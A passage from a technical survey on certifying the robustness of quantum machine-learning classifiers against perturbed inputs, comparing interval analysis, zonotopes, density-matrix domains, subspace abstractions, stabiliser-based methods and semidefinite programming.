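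A Hadamard gate has entries ±1/√2, so it multiplies equal half-widths by 2/√2 = √2. Two in a row leave every state unchanged, but interval analysis doubles the half-widths. A layer of Hadamard gates on n qubits is a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix with entries ±2^(−n/2), so it multiplies equal half-widths by 2ⁿ · 2^(−n/2) = 2^(n/2), which is 16 for 8 qubits. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, no n-qubit gate with real entries can multiply them by more than 2^(n/2).

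Adding up outcomes loses even more precision. One example is a circuit of n qubits that never interact. Each qubit starts in |0⟩, rotates about the y axis by its own input near π/2, then passes through a Hadamard gate. The label is the measured value of the first qubit, which is always 0 without perturbation. The label changes only when the first input moves by π/2 ≈ 1.57, and the other inputs don't affect it.

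If every input may move by ε, the encoded amplitudes all have half-widths of about 2^(−n/2) · nε/2, and the Hadamard layer raises them to nε/2. The first qubit reads 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the outcomes, so interval analysis bounds the probability of label 1 only by

2ⁿ⁻¹ (nε/2)².

This falls below one half only if ε is smaller than 2/(n·2^(n/2)). Plain intervals can therefore certify perturbations only up to about 0.125 for 4 qubits, 0.016 for 8 and 0.0005 for 16, while the true tolerance stays at 1.57. Splitting the input range into smaller boxes restores precision, but certifying a perturbation of 0.5 with 8 qubits would take roughly 32 pieces per input, or 10¹² boxes in total.

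### A box around a ball of states

These numbers assume small data intervals. The initial box is much larger if the verifier has to cover every state within a given infidelity η, as in Guan and colleagues' definition of robustness. An attacker can put nearly the whole change into one amplitude, which then moves by almost √η. For η = 0.005, the box needs a half-width of about 0.071, which is more than the typical 8-qubit amplitude of 0.0625. The box then contains states orthogonal to the input before the first gate acts. One Hadamard layer raises the half-width to 1.13, and most of the intervals then contain the whole range from −1 to 1.

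Interval analysis suits small changes to the data far better than arbitrary changes to the state with the same worst-case infidelity. Suppose that each of 8 features rotates its own qubit about the y axis by an angle near π/2. If every angle can change by up to 0.05, the infidelity is at most 0.005. Each amplitude then lies between 0.051 and 0.076, a half-width of 0.0125, and its imaginary part stays at zero. The box around the ball of all states within that infidelity instead lets the real part of each amplitude range from −0.008 to 0.133 and the imaginary part vary by ±0.07. With amplitude encoding of a uniform image of 256 pixels, the half-width for the same infidelity is about 0.0044, which is 16 times smaller than for the ball. The intervals still grow from gate to gate in both cases.

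### Steps that lose nothing

Some steps are exact, starting with encoding onto a basis state such as |0…0⟩, provided that each input ranges over a closed interval. Every new amplitude is then a single sine or cosine times a constant, so there is no sum of dependent terms that could widen its interval. When several inputs each rotate their own qubit, the amplitudes are products of independent factors, so their intervals are still exact.

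Assolini and colleagues also prove that the analysis is exact for gates whose matrix has one nonzero entry in each row and column. Such gates only reorder amplitudes and multiply them by constants. Examples are the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1, and rotations about the x or y axis by multiples of π.

However, the theorem is too broad. It is stated for every matrix of this shape, but its proof does not cover constants that are neither real nor purely imaginary. Multiplying by such a constant rotates the rectangle in the complex plane, and the analysis must then enclose it in a larger upright rectangle. In the paper's own example, a rotation by π/4 ± 0.2 starting from 1 produces an arc on the unit circle. After a further rotation by π/3, the imaginary part lies between 0.895 and 0.998, but the analysis gives the interval [0.755, 1.139]. A gate that changes only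 phases can therefore also cause a loss of precision, unless its phases are multiples of 90 degrees.

The last exact case is the measurement of states whose amplitudes are each purely real or purely imaginary, because the probability of an outcome is then the square of one number. The interval is exact for each outcome separately, but adding the probabilities of the outcomes in a class can still lose precision because those probabilities depend on one another.

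### The remedies on a two-qubit circuit

Assolini and colleagues borrow three remedies from neural network verification and test them on a circuit with two qubits, q₀ and q₁. The circuit first rotates q₀ and q₁ about the x axis by two inputs, 6.0 and 2.7. It then applies two trained rotations about the y axis (0.99 on q₀ and −0.50 on q₁), a controlled-NOT gate from q₀ to q₁, and two more trained rotations (3.27 on q₀ and −0.69 on q₁). The value of q₀ is the label. Without perturbation, label 1 has probability 0.74. The analysis must determine whether label 1 remains more likely when each input may change by up to 0.5.

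The circuit is small enough to settle the question by hand. The probability of label 1 works out as

p₁ = ½ + ½ cos x₀ (0.544 + 0.051 cos x₁),

which ranges from 0.675 to 0.757 over the permitted inputs. The bracket is always positive, so the label changes only when cos x₀ changes sign. That happens when x₀ has moved by 1.29. The classifier is robust at 0.5 with plenty of room.

Plain interval analysis bounds the probability of label 1 by [0.407, 1.221] and that of label 0 by [0.126, 0.640]. These intervals overlap, so the result is inconclusive. The interval for label 1 is ten times as wide as the true range and extends well above 1, the largest possible probability. Part of the excess comes from the last gate, which acts on an unmeasured qubit. Removing this gate cannot change the label probabilities, but it narrows the interval for label 1 to [0.465, 1.066].

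**Clipping** removes impossible values. After each step, the verifier cuts the real and imaginary parts of the amplitudes back to [−1, 1], and after the measurement it cuts the probability of each outcome back to [0, 1]. Both cuts are sound because no valid quantum state has values outside these ranges. In the one-qubit example, clipping turns [−1.216, −0.722] into [−1, −0.722]. The end nearer to zero doesn't move, so the lower bound on the probability of outcome 1 is 0.52, while the true minimum is 0.94. In the two-qubit example, clipping does nothing, because no amplitude interval leaves [−1, 1] and only the sum of two outcome probabilities exceeds 1. Clipping can't help much with larger registers either, because their amplitudes are typically small. With 8 qubits, a typical amplitude is 0.0625, so an interval has to become very wide before it reaches 1.

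**Merging the trained gates** directly reduces the growth of the intervals. The trained gates are fixed matrices, so the verifier can multiply them together exactly and apply the product to the box in one step. This never loosens the bounds, because every entry of |VU| is at most the matching entry of |V||U|. Applying the four trained rotations one by one multiplies equal half-widths by 2.24, while the merged matrix multiplies them by between 1.44 and 1.91, depending on the amplitude. The intervals shrink to [0.448, 1.108] for label 1 and [0.165, 0.462] for label 0. The merged matrix has 4ⁿ entries for n qubits, which is trivial for 2 qubits but unmanageable for 20.

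**Splitting the input** works as it does for neural networks. Assolini and colleagues split the interval for x₀ at 6, analyse the two halves with merged gates, and take the union of the results. The interval for label 1 is now [0.461, 1.04] and the interval for label 0 is [0.176, 0.444]. These no longer overlap, which proves the label is robust.

| Analysis | Label 0 | Label 1 | Do the intervals separate? | Is label 0 always below ½? |
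|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0.126, 0.640] | [0.407, 1.221] | no | not shown |
| Merged gates | [0.165, 0.462] | [0.448, 1.108] | no | yes |
| Merged gates, split input | [0.176, 0.444] | [0.461, 1.04] | yes | yes |
| True range | [0.243, 0.325] | [0.675, 0.757] | yes | yes |

The last column of the table shows that the split was unnecessary. With merged gates, label 0 has a probability of at most 0.462. The two probabilities add up to 1, so label 1 has at least 0.538 and is always the more likely label. Assolini and colleagues compare the two intervals as if they were independent and conclude that they cannot yet verify the circuit. In the one-qubit example, the same subtraction gives the true minimum for outcome 1. Outcome 0 has a probability of at most 0.061, so outcome 1 has at least 0.939. Normalisation causes the loss of precision, but using it once at the end recovers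 a good part of that precision with a single subtraction.

Could the verifier also merge the encoding gates, by keeping the inputs as symbols and simplifying the formulas? Assolini and colleagues state that this does not improve precision. Their evidence is a circuit that rotates one qubit about the x axis by one input and then about the y axis by another. Plain intervals put one component in [0.564, 0.660], and after rewriting the product of cosines as a sum they get the wider interval [0.548, 0.670]. (The numbers match a perturbation of 0.1, not the stated 1.) But in that circuit the plain intervals are already exact, because each input occurs once in each component, and the rewriting makes each occur twice. The earlier one-qubit example goes the other way. There, x occurs in both a cosine and a sine, and the identity

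(cos(x/2) + sin(x/2))/√2 = sin(x/2 + π/4)

reduces the two occurrences to one, which gives the exact range. Rewriting therefore helps when it reduces the number of times an input occurs, and the proposition holds only in the weaker form that its proof supports: symbolic encoding doesn't always help.

Assolini and colleagues also prove that the verification problem is NP-hard, so no combination of remedies is likely to be fast on every circuit.

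### Experiments on flowers and digits

For their experiments, Assolini and colleagues added interval arithmetic to PennyLane, a software library for quantum machine learning. They trained three kinds of classifier on small tasks. Two of them, QCL and CCQC, use petal and sepal measurements to distinguish two species of iris. The third, PV, distinguishes two handwritten digits in images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

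For each input, the program searches for the largest perturbation at which it can still prove that the label holds. It doubles the perturbation until the proof fails, then narrows down the limit by bisection. Each attempt merges the trained gates and, where the intervals overlap, repeatedly splits the widest input interval until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or reached a preset precision. The published figures are averages over ten randomly chosen test inputs, so they do not show what share of a dataset the method can verify at a fixed perturbation.

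The 2025 paper gives no running times. Assolini's doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantics and Analysis of Quantum Programs* (2026), has a newer version of the work that includes running times and changes some of the results.

| Classifier and task | Qubits | Encoding rotations | Trained angles | Accuracy | Mean certified perturbation | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCL, iris | 4 | 4 | 4 | 76% | 0.075 | 128 s |
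| CCQC, iris | 2 | 5 | 36 | 100% | 0.124 (thesis: 0.122) | 10 s |
| PV, digits 0 and 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 95% | 0.0048 | 570 s |
| PV, digits 2 and 6 (2025 only) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 78% | 0.0022 | not given |
| PV, digits 2 and 3 (thesis only) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 61% | 0.0005 | 78 s |

The thesis's table replaces the pair 2 and 6 with 2 and 3, but its discussion still quotes the older figures. None of the circuits has more than 4 qubits, or 16 amplitudes, but the digits 0 and 1 took nine and a half minutes on average. The number of inputs is a more likely cause than the number of qubits, since halving every interval once produces 16 boxes for 4 inputs and 65,536 for 16.

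The rows are hard to compare. The QCL circuit uses the four measurements of each iris directly as encoding angles. The CCQC circuit has five encoding angles, so its perturbation probably acts on angles computed from those measurements. CCQC's larger figure alone therefore does not show that it is the more robust classifier.

A certified perturbation is only a lower bound on the true tolerance, so the low figures for digits do not imply that small perturbations can change the classification, although Assolini and colleagues read them as a sign of this. An extra rotation by ε moves a state by at most sin(ε/2) in trace distance, and the gates after it do not increase that distance. With k encoding rotations, the probability of a label therefore changes by at most k sin(ε/2). For the digits 0 and 1, k is 16 and ε is 0.0048, which gives 0.038. If the classifier decides at one half, any image whose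 label has a probability above 0.54 is therefore robust at that perturbation. This proof takes one line, whereas the interval analysis took nine minutes. Either the classifier was close to undecided on most of the ten images, or the interval analysis stopped well short of the true tolerance. Counterexamples just above the certified values would show which is true, but neither version reports any.

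Interval analysis sometimes certifies larger perturbations than the one-line bound. For the two-qubit circuit, the one-line bound certifies a perturbation of 0.24, about half of what intervals achieve. For QCL, it would match the mean certified perturbation only on inputs whose label has a probability of at least 0.65. Intervals take the particular circuit into account, which can outweigh their imprecision when there are few inputs and few qubits.

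### Later work

The 2025 paper claims to offer the first provable guarantees for variational circuits. Assolini corrects this in the thesis, crediting Guan and colleagues, among others, with earlier guarantees and identifying the new contribution as guarantees against perturbations of the classical data before encoding. The thesis also introduces an error. The 2025 paper says that a circuit is robust if the interval test succeeds, but the thesis says "iff" (if and only if). The two-qubit circuit is a counterexample to the stronger statement, because it is robust but fails the test with plain intervals.

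*Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* (2026) uses intervals with splitting to prove a result about a variational circuit that isn't a classifier. It concerns QAOA, a quantum optimisation algorithm whose gates also have adjustable angles. Its computations use a library that encloses each real number in an interval and accounts for rounding errors. A soundness theorem about exact arithmetic doesn't cover these errors, so a verifier has to handle them separately. An independent program then rebuilds every box from the recorded splits and checks that the boxes cover the whole domain. A robustness certificate obtained by splitting could come with the same kind of check.

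*Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Andrews, Kim and Mishra, 2026) uses intervals during training instead of afterwards. The method tracks lower and upper bounds through the circuit and trains the classifier so that these bounds guarantee the correct label. When a classifier is already trained, a loose bound can leave a robust input unproved, but training with the bounds can move the parameters towards values that make them tight enough. The guarantee covers the samples and perturbation sizes used in training. The paper also compares the accuracy of two implementations, one using intervals and the other using affine arithmetic, which records linear dependencies between variables.

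## Abstract domains other than intervals

Abstract interpretation can use shapes other than boxes. Lin and colleagues reject the whole method for quantum models, but Assolini's thesis makes the narrower claim that quantum programs need new domains because existing ones miss quantum phenomena such as entanglement (correlations that can't be captured by describing each qubit separately). For robustness, the question is which shapes can follow a small set of states through a circuit without growing.

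### Shapes that follow a gate exactly

Zonotopes, unlike axis-aligned boxes, can rotate with a gate. *Out of the Shadows* (2025), a paper on neural network verification, gives the rule that the map z → Wz + b sends a zonotope with centre c and edge vectors g₁, …, g_q exactly to the zonotope with centre Wc + b and edge vectors Wg₁, …, Wg_q. A gate is such a map with b = 0, so trained gates add no error, however many there are.

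The same rule holds for constrained zonotopes, whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations. They can represent any convex polytope (*Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes*, 2025), so they also cover bounded star sets.

The error comes from the encoding, because sines and cosines are not affine. Assolini and colleagues published results only for boxes, so the numbers below are hand calculations. Their one-qubit example rotates a qubit by an input x within 0.5 of π/2, then by a fixed π/2. With x = π/2 + 0.5e and e between −1 and 1,

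cos(x/2) = 0.696 − 0.175e ± 0.011,  sin(x/2) = 0.696 + 0.175e ± 0.011.

The second rotation adds the two, which cancels e. The imaginary part of a₁ then lies in [−1.000, −0.969], which matches the true range to three decimals, whereas interval analysis gave [−1.216, −0.722]. The computed range for the other amplitude is slightly too wide, at ±0.263 instead of ±0.247, because the two error terms don't cancel. Halving the permitted change in x divides these errors by about four.

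Measurement adds a second error because probabilities are squared magnitudes of amplitudes. A verifier that gives each amplitude its own interval before squaring loses the dependencies that the zonotope preserved. If it keeps them, it must compare two labels by minimising a difference of sums of squares over a polytope, which is NP-hard in general.

A ball is simpler still. Take all vectors v within Euclidean distance r of a state vector c. A gate U preserves lengths, so

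‖Uv − Uc‖ = ‖v − c‖ ≤ r.

Gates are also reversible, so every vector within r of Uc comes from a vector in the original ball. The reachable set is therefore exactly the ball of radius r around Uc, and the verifier only has to simulate the circuit once, on c. For 8 qubits and infidelities up to 0.005, the radius stays at 0.071 even after a thousand gates. The box around the same ball reaches half-widths of 1.13 after one layer of Hadamard gates.

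The ball is also tight for the one-qubit classifier. After the trained rotation, the ball around the first central state touches the decision boundary at r = 0.0436. This corresponds to an infidelity of 0.0019, the same robustness radius found earlier on the Bloch sphere.

With all of these shapes, the dimension still grows exponentially with the number of qubits, n. The centre of a ball has 2ⁿ complex entries, and so does every edge vector of a zonotope. If the encoding adds one error term per real coordinate, a zonotope for 8 qubits takes about 2 megabytes, and one for 20 qubits takes about 35 terabytes.

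### Phase and convexity

Amplitude vectors have two further drawbacks. The first is that v and −v represent the same state. A box, zonotope or ball that contains both also contains their midpoint, the zero vector, at which every outcome has probability zero. An enclosure of all the vectors that represent even one state is therefore useless.

The verifier can avoid this by choosing one vector per state, for example the one whose inner product with c is real and positive. A state with infidelity η relative to c then lies at distance √(2 − 2√(1 − η)) from c, which gives the radius of 0.071 used above. Data perturbations don't require this choice, because the encoding circuit produces one vector for each input.

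The second drawback is that the set of pure states is not convex. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), which has length 0.71 and so is not a state. The midpoint of any two different unit vectors has length less than 1, so every convex shape that contains two states also contains vectors that aren't states. Star sets cannot enforce normalisation with an extra constraint, because their constraints are linear and normalisation is quadratic.

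Density matrices remove both problems with state vectors. The global phase cancels in |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, and the average of two density matrices is another density matrix. Having trace 1 is a linear constraint, so a star set can include it. Gates, noise and measurement probabilities are all linear in the density matrix, so a zonotope of density matrices passes through them exactly, and only the encoding adds error.

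The two-qubit circuit from the interval experiments shows how much this can help. Two qubits have 15 coordinates of the form tr(Pρ), where P is a product of Pauli matrices; they extend the Bloch vector. Working backwards from the measurement, the probability of label 1 is

p₁ = 0.5 + 0.272 tr((Z⊗I)ρ) + 0.026 tr((Z⊗Z)ρ) + terms that vanish for these inputs.

For the encoded state, the two coordinates are cos x₀ and cos x₀ cos x₁. When each input can change by up to 0.5, they lie in [0.709, 1] and [−1, −0.417]. Treating these intervals as independent gives a range of [0.667, 0.761] for p₁, and the true range is [0.675, 0.757]. Interval arithmetic on the amplitudes gave [0.448, 1.108], even with merged gates. Both calculations use interval arithmetic, but the new one uses coordinates in which the rest of the circuit is linear.

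The difference is larger for the n qubits that never interact. There, the probability of label 1 is (1 − sin x)/2, which depends only on the first input, x. The verifier can certify every change below π/2, the full tolerance, whereas plain intervals on amplitudes certified changes only up to 0.016 with 8 qubits.

But density matrices don't always solve the problem. If the label is the value of one qubit and the circuit has no noise, the difference between the two label probabilities is a weighted sum of the 4ⁿ coordinates. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so their absolute values can add up to as much as 2ⁿ, or 256 for 8 qubits. A circuit that spreads the weights widely can therefore make independent intervals useless again. Density matrices also have a larger dimension, 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ.

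### Subspaces of small groups of qubits

Abstract domains designed for quantum programs avoid listing amplitudes. *Quantum entanglement analysis based on abstract interpretation* (Perdrix, 2008) presents an early one, which records which qubits may be entangled and whether each qubit is in a standard basis state, such as |0⟩, or a diagonal one, such as |+⟩. This is enough to show that the three qubits of a teleportation circuit end up unentangled, but the domain contains no probabilities.

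Yu and Palsberg (2021), in *Quantum Abstract Interpretation*, represent an abstract state as a tuple of projections, each on a small group of qubits. A projection is a matrix P with P = P† = P² that represents a subspace. A quantum state satisfies the tuple if its part on each group lies entirely in that group's subspace.

For each gate, the analysis updates the groups of qubits one at a time. It adds the qubits the gate acts on to the group and intersects all the subspaces known for qubits within the enlarged group. It then applies the gate to the intersection, drops the added qubits and keeps the smallest subspace that contains what remains.

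A circuit for the three-qubit GHZ state, (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, shows one such step. The circuit starts in |000⟩ and applies a Hadamard gate to qubit 1, then a controlled-NOT from qubit 1 to qubit 2, then another from qubit 2 to qubit 3. If the analysis tracks the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), then before the last gate it has confined the first pair to the single state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and the second pair to the span of |00⟩ and |10⟩.

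The last gate acts on qubits 2 and 3, so the subspace of the second pair becomes the span of |00⟩ and |11⟩. For the first pair, the analysis has to include qubit 3. The intersection leaves only (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 with qubit 3 in |0⟩, which the gate turns into the GHZ state. Dropping qubit 3 then leaves an equal mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩, so the first pair gets the same span as the second. Together, the two pairs confine the three qubits to the span of |000⟩ and |111⟩.

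The method scales because the matrices stay small. For 300 qubits, 299 4×4 matrices, one for each neighbouring pair, can describe the span of |0…0⟩ and |1…1⟩, while the full state vector has about 10⁹⁰ entries. Yu and Palsberg used a laptop to verify assertions about 300-qubit circuits for GHZ states, the Bernstein–Vazirani algorithm and Grover's algorithm.

However, such an assertion doesn't determine a label. The span of |000⟩ and |111⟩ contains both of those states and the GHZ state, but the probability of measuring 1 on the first qubit is 0 for |000⟩, 1 for |111⟩ and ½ for the GHZ state.

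Perturbed inputs make the problem worse, by an elementary argument that is not from Yu and Palsberg. Suppose the verifier has to cover every pure state near |ψ⟩. For any state |φ⟩ orthogonal to |ψ⟩, the neighbourhood contains cos(t)|ψ⟩ + sin(t)|φ⟩ for small enough t > 0. A subspace that contains this state and |ψ⟩ also contains |φ⟩, so only the whole space covers the neighbourhood, however small the neighbourhood is. Data perturbations have the same effect, since rotating a qubit by two slightly different angles gives two independent vectors, which span its whole state space. A subspace does not record how far its states are from |ψ⟩, so the analysis cannot distinguish a small perturbation from an arbitrary one.

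Analyzing subspaces more precisely would not help. *Abstract interpretation, Hoare logic, and incorrectness logic for quantum programs* (2022) proves that abstract interpretation is exact if it tracks one subspace for all the qubits together, but generally loses precision if it tracks local subspaces. When the input may vary in every direction, even the exact version starts from the whole space.

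One useful exception is a subspace proof that the label qubit ends up in |0⟩ with certainty for the unperturbed input. Such a proof implies that the label is robust. Because no channel reduces fidelity, an input with infidelity η still gives 0 with probability at least 1 − η. However, the bound on the perturbation comes from the fidelity, and trained classifiers are rarely certain; the two-qubit example gives its label a probability of only 0.74.

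### Later work with local projections

Yu and Palsberg's method uses groups chosen in advance. In *Scalable Equivalence Checking and Verification of Shallow Quantum Circuits*, Yu, Trinh and Reps (2025) instead let the groups grow with the circuit, at most doubling in size with each layer of gates. For a fixed input, the circuit's actual output is then the only state that satisfies all the constraints. Computing the constraints for a random circuit with 100 qubits and 6 layers took 19.8 seconds. The time grows linearly with the number of qubits but exponentially with depth.

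A shallow classifier with one fixed data point is a circuit of this kind, so the constraints describe its output exactly, including the amplitudes. A different data point gives a different output and needs new constraints. The same paper also tests whether two circuits always produce the same state, but robustness only requires the outputs to be close. The paper cites Ji and Wu's result that checking approximate equality is QMA-hard, the quantum counterpart of NP-hard, even for circuits of constant depth.

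Yu, Palsberg and Reps (2025), in *SAQR-QC*, add probabilities to the projections. Their logic attaches to each small group of qubits an observable, a matrix A whose expected value is tr(Aρ). If A and B stand for the combined observables before and after a circuit C, a proof can establish that

tr(Aρ) ≤ tr(B C(ρ))

for every input ρ that satisfies the projections. For a classifier with two labels, B could be the measurement of one label. Any input with tr(Aρ) above ½ would then get that label, and tr(Aρ) changes only slightly when ρ does. This is the kind of statement a robustness proof needs. The paper doesn't apply the logic to classifiers, though, and a person has to construct each proof by hand. One of its two case studies shows that phase estimation, a component of Shor's factoring algorithm, gives the best estimate of the last few bits with probability at least 4/π², or about 0.41.

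### Abstract stabiliser simulation

Bichsel, Paradis and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraqt*, start from a simulation method that is already efficient for some circuits. A product of Pauli matrices Q stabilises a state if Q|ψ⟩ = |ψ⟩, and n suitable stabilisers determine an n-qubit state:

ρ = Πⱼ (I + Qⱼ)/2.

Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates, turn each Pauli product into another one. A simulator can therefore update n Pauli products instead of 2ⁿ amplitudes. For example, Z⊗I and I⊗Z stabilise |00⟩, and applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit changes them to X⊗I and I⊗X.

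Other gates, such as the T gate, break this pattern. The T gate multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4) and is a sum of two Pauli terms, d₁I + d₂Z. Applying it on both sides of ρ therefore turns one summand into four, and a second T gate can make sixteen. Abstraqt merges the summands into a single abstract summand, which records how many there were, an interval each for the modulus and phase of their coefficients, and a set of possible Pauli matrices and signs. In a two-qubit example, the four coefficients after a T gate have moduli between 0.15 and 0.85 and phases between −π/2 and π/2, so the merged summand records these ranges and the number 4.

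How much precision merging loses depends on the measurement. In that example, Abstraqt proves that measuring the upper qubit gives the outcome |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 with probability exactly 0. This follows from the Pauli products, whatever the coefficients are. For the lower qubit, Abstraqt only bounds the probability of reading 0 to the interval [0, 1.7]. The true value is ½, because all four basis states are equally likely.

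Bichsel and colleagues tested Abstraqt on 12 types of circuit with 62 qubits and up to about 28,000 gates. The task was to prove that the last qubit returns to |0⟩. Abstraqt proved this for all ten random instances of each type, each in under three minutes. The best competitor, a simulator called QuiZX, solved 22% of the instances, and Yu and Palsberg's tool solved none. Bichsel and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the circuits to suit Abstraqt, and that it quickly loses precision on general circuits with T gates.

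That weakness matters for classifiers, whose trained gates are mostly rotations by arbitrary angles. Unlike a subspace, an abstract summand could represent a small perturbation, since an uncertain angle would only widen the interval for the coefficient. But each further merged T gate can multiply the upper bound on a probability by 3.4, because four summands then share a coefficient bound of 0.85. After ten further gates, an upper bound of 1.7 could grow to about 350,000. Bichsel and colleagues suggest keeping several summands instead of one, which is slower but more precise.

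### Automata and barrier certificates

*Challenges in Quantum Programs Analysis* (Assolini, Di Pierro and Mastroeni, 2026) surveys these methods and tree automata, which are finite sets of rules that describe sets of trees. The tool AutoQ represents a quantum state as a binary tree with an amplitude at each leaf. It passes a whole set of states through a circuit and checks whether all the results belong to a specified set. A newer type of automaton needs at most quadratic time per gate and can verify a family of circuits for every number of qubits at once.

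Lin and colleagues' objection about infinite sets of states does apply to the basic version. With a fixed number of qubits and finitely many leaf values, an automaton can describe only finitely many states, so it cannot cover a neighbourhood, which contains infinitely many. A later version allows symbolic variables at the leaves, which could remove this limit, but the survey describes its use for relations between states, not for robustness. Interval analysis is the only method for abstracting quantum states that the survey links to robustness against perturbed inputs.

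Researchers have also applied barrier certificates to quantum circuits. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is at most zero on every permitted input, never increases as the circuit runs and is positive on every bad output. Finding such a function proves that no permitted input leads to a bad output, without computing the reachable set. For the ball of state vectors with centre c and radius r, a simple certificate is the squared distance at each step between the perturbed vector and the one simulated from c, minus r². Gates leave this value unchanged, so it proves that the whole ball gets the same label as c if every vector with another label lies further than r from the final simulated state. In a noisy circuit, the trace distance between density matrices can replace the distance between vectors, since no channel increases it.

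## Exact local verification by semidefinite programming

For local robustness, Guan and colleagues compute the distance from an input to the nearest state with another label, without constructing an enclosure. They argue that this is a convex optimisation problem because a quantum classifier is linear in the density matrix and density matrices form a convex set. Every local optimum is therefore also a global one, so a solver can't get stuck at a misclassified state that is further away than the nearest.

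### The nearest state with another label

Suppose the classifier gives ρ the label l. For every other label k, the method solves

minimise 1 − F(ρ, σ)
subject to σ ≥ 0, tr σ = 1, tr[(M_l − M_k) ℰ(σ)] ≤ 0,

where σ ≥ 0 means that σ is positive semidefinite. The first two constraints make σ a density matrix. The third requires outcome k to be at least as probable as outcome l, so that σ either has a different label or sits on the boundary. The smallest optimal value over all k is the robustness radius. If no state satisfies the constraints for some k, that label contributes an infinite value.

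The third constraint seems to require running the circuit on an unknown state. Linearity avoids this. Every channel ℰ has an adjoint ℰ† with

tr(M ℰ(σ)) = tr(ℰ†(M) σ),

and for a noise-free circuit U, ℰ†(M) is simply U†MU. The verifier can therefore start from the measurement, work backwards through the circuit once, and store the matrix A = ℰ†(M_l − M_k). The constraint becomes tr(Aσ) ≤ 0, a single linear inequality. However deep the circuit, the states that prefer k to l lie on one side of a flat boundary.

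### Fidelity as a matrix constraint

A semidefinite program (SDP) has a linear objective, and fidelity contains matrix square roots. Watrous (2012), in *Simpler semidefinite programs for completely bounded norms*, gives a way round this:

√F(ρ, σ) = max Re tr X subject to ( ρ  X ; X†  σ ) ≥ 0,

with the semicolon separating the two rows of a block matrix. The idea is easiest to see when ρ and σ are single numbers p and q. The matrix (p  x ; x*  q) is positive semidefinite exactly when |x|² ≤ pq, so the largest possible x is √(pq). For diagonal matrices the same argument gives Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which measures the overlap of two probability distributions. In general, the block constraint holds exactly when X = √ρ K √σ for some matrix K that lengthens no vector, and the best K gives the fidelity.

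Watrous defines fidelity without the outer square, so the left-hand side has a square root. *Semidefinite Programming in Quantum Information Science* (2023) derives an equivalent program for the squared convention.

Since σ enters the block matrix linearly, the solver can vary σ and X together:

maximise Re tr X
subject to ( ρ  X ; X†  σ ) ≥ 0, tr σ = 1, tr(Aσ) ≤ 0.

If the maximum is m, the smallest infidelity for label k is 1 − m². The optimal σ is the adversarial example, so a failed proof comes with a counterexample. The drawback is that the block matrix has twice as many rows as ρ, which means 512 instead of 256 for 8 qubits.

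### A quick test from the output probabilities

Guan and colleagues also give a test that needs no optimisation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest outcome probabilities for ρ. No state with infidelity below

½(√p₁ − √p₂)²

can have another label.

The proof starts from the fact that neither a channel nor a measurement can reduce fidelity. If q_c are the outcome probabilities for σ, then

√F(ρ, σ) ≤ Σ_c √(p_c q_c).

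Now suppose that σ has another label k, so q_k ≥ q_l, while p_l ≥ p_k. Replacing both √p_l and √p_k by their average (√p_l + √p_k)/2 can't lower the sum, because the larger of the two was multiplied by the smaller of √q_l and √q_k. The new sum is the inner product of two vectors. The one made of the √q_c has length 1, and the squared length of the other is

1 − p_l − p_k + ½(√p_l + √p_k)² = 1 − ½(√p_l − √p_k)².

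By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, F(ρ, σ) is at most this number. The bound on the infidelity is smallest when k is the runner-up, which gives the formula with p₁ and p₂. (The original proof reaches the same bound with Lagrange multipliers.)

This is a reachability argument. It uses a ball around the original output distribution that contains every distribution the perturbed inputs can produce, and checks that every distribution in the ball gets the same label. The ball works better than a box of amplitudes because its shape matches the distance measure used to bound the input perturbation.

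The full algorithm runs the quick test on each state of a dataset and certifies those whose bound exceeds ε. For each remaining state, it solves the SDP once per wrong label and returns either a certificate or an adversarial example. The combination is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The quick test alone gives a lower bound on the robust accuracy. Lin and colleagues call this test "complete", although it is sound but incomplete. It needs only the outcome probabilities, so an experimenter can also apply it to a quantum processor whose noise is unknown.

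### One qubit with and without noise

Take a qubit in the state √0.75|0⟩ + √0.25|1⟩, measured along z without any gates. The outcome probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the quick test gives

½(0.866 − 0.5)² = 0.067.

For the exact radius, A is the Pauli matrix Z, and the constraint tr(Zσ) ≤ 0 describes the lower half of the Bloch ball. The nearest state in it is |+⟩, on the equator, with infidelity 1 − (0.866 + 0.5)²/2 = 0.067, which is the radius both methods give.

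Depolarising noise of strength 0.5 (0.375 in VeriQR's convention, which splits the noise among the three Pauli matrices) just before the measurement halves the Bloch vector. The probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375, and the radius given by the quick test falls to 0.016. The exact radius remains 0.067, because A is now Z/2 and tr(Zσ)/2 ≤ 0 describes the same half of the ball as before. The noise brings the two probabilities closer together but moves no input across the boundary. The quick test cannot distinguish this case from a noise-free classifier whose input is near the boundary.

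Other noise can move the boundary. Under amplitude damping of strength 0.2, a qubit in |1⟩ decays to |0⟩ with probability 0.2, so label 1 requires an input with z below −0.25. The radius of the example state rises to 0.143, and that of its mirror image below the equator falls from 0.067 to 0.018. Noise can therefore improve local robustness for some channels and inputs. Lin and colleagues concluded from their experiments that it cannot, but they tested only random, bit-flip, phase-flip and depolarising noise.

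The agreement in the noise-free case holds for any number of qubits, provided that the measurement is projective, meaning that each M_c is a projection, as when a circuit reads out one qubit. With two labels, the final state of a pure input |ψ⟩ is

U|ψ⟩ = √p₁|a⟩ + √p₂|b⟩,

where |a⟩ always gives the first label and |b⟩ the second. The input

|φ⟩ = U†(|a⟩ + |b⟩)/√2

makes the labels equally likely, and its infidelity from |ψ⟩ is 1 − (√p₁ + √p₂)²/2 = ½(√p₁ − √p₂)². The quick test is therefore exact. The same holds for mixed inputs and for more than two labels. An exact verifier for such a classifier has to do no more than simulate the circuit once per input and compare two probabilities.

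### What the exact answer costs

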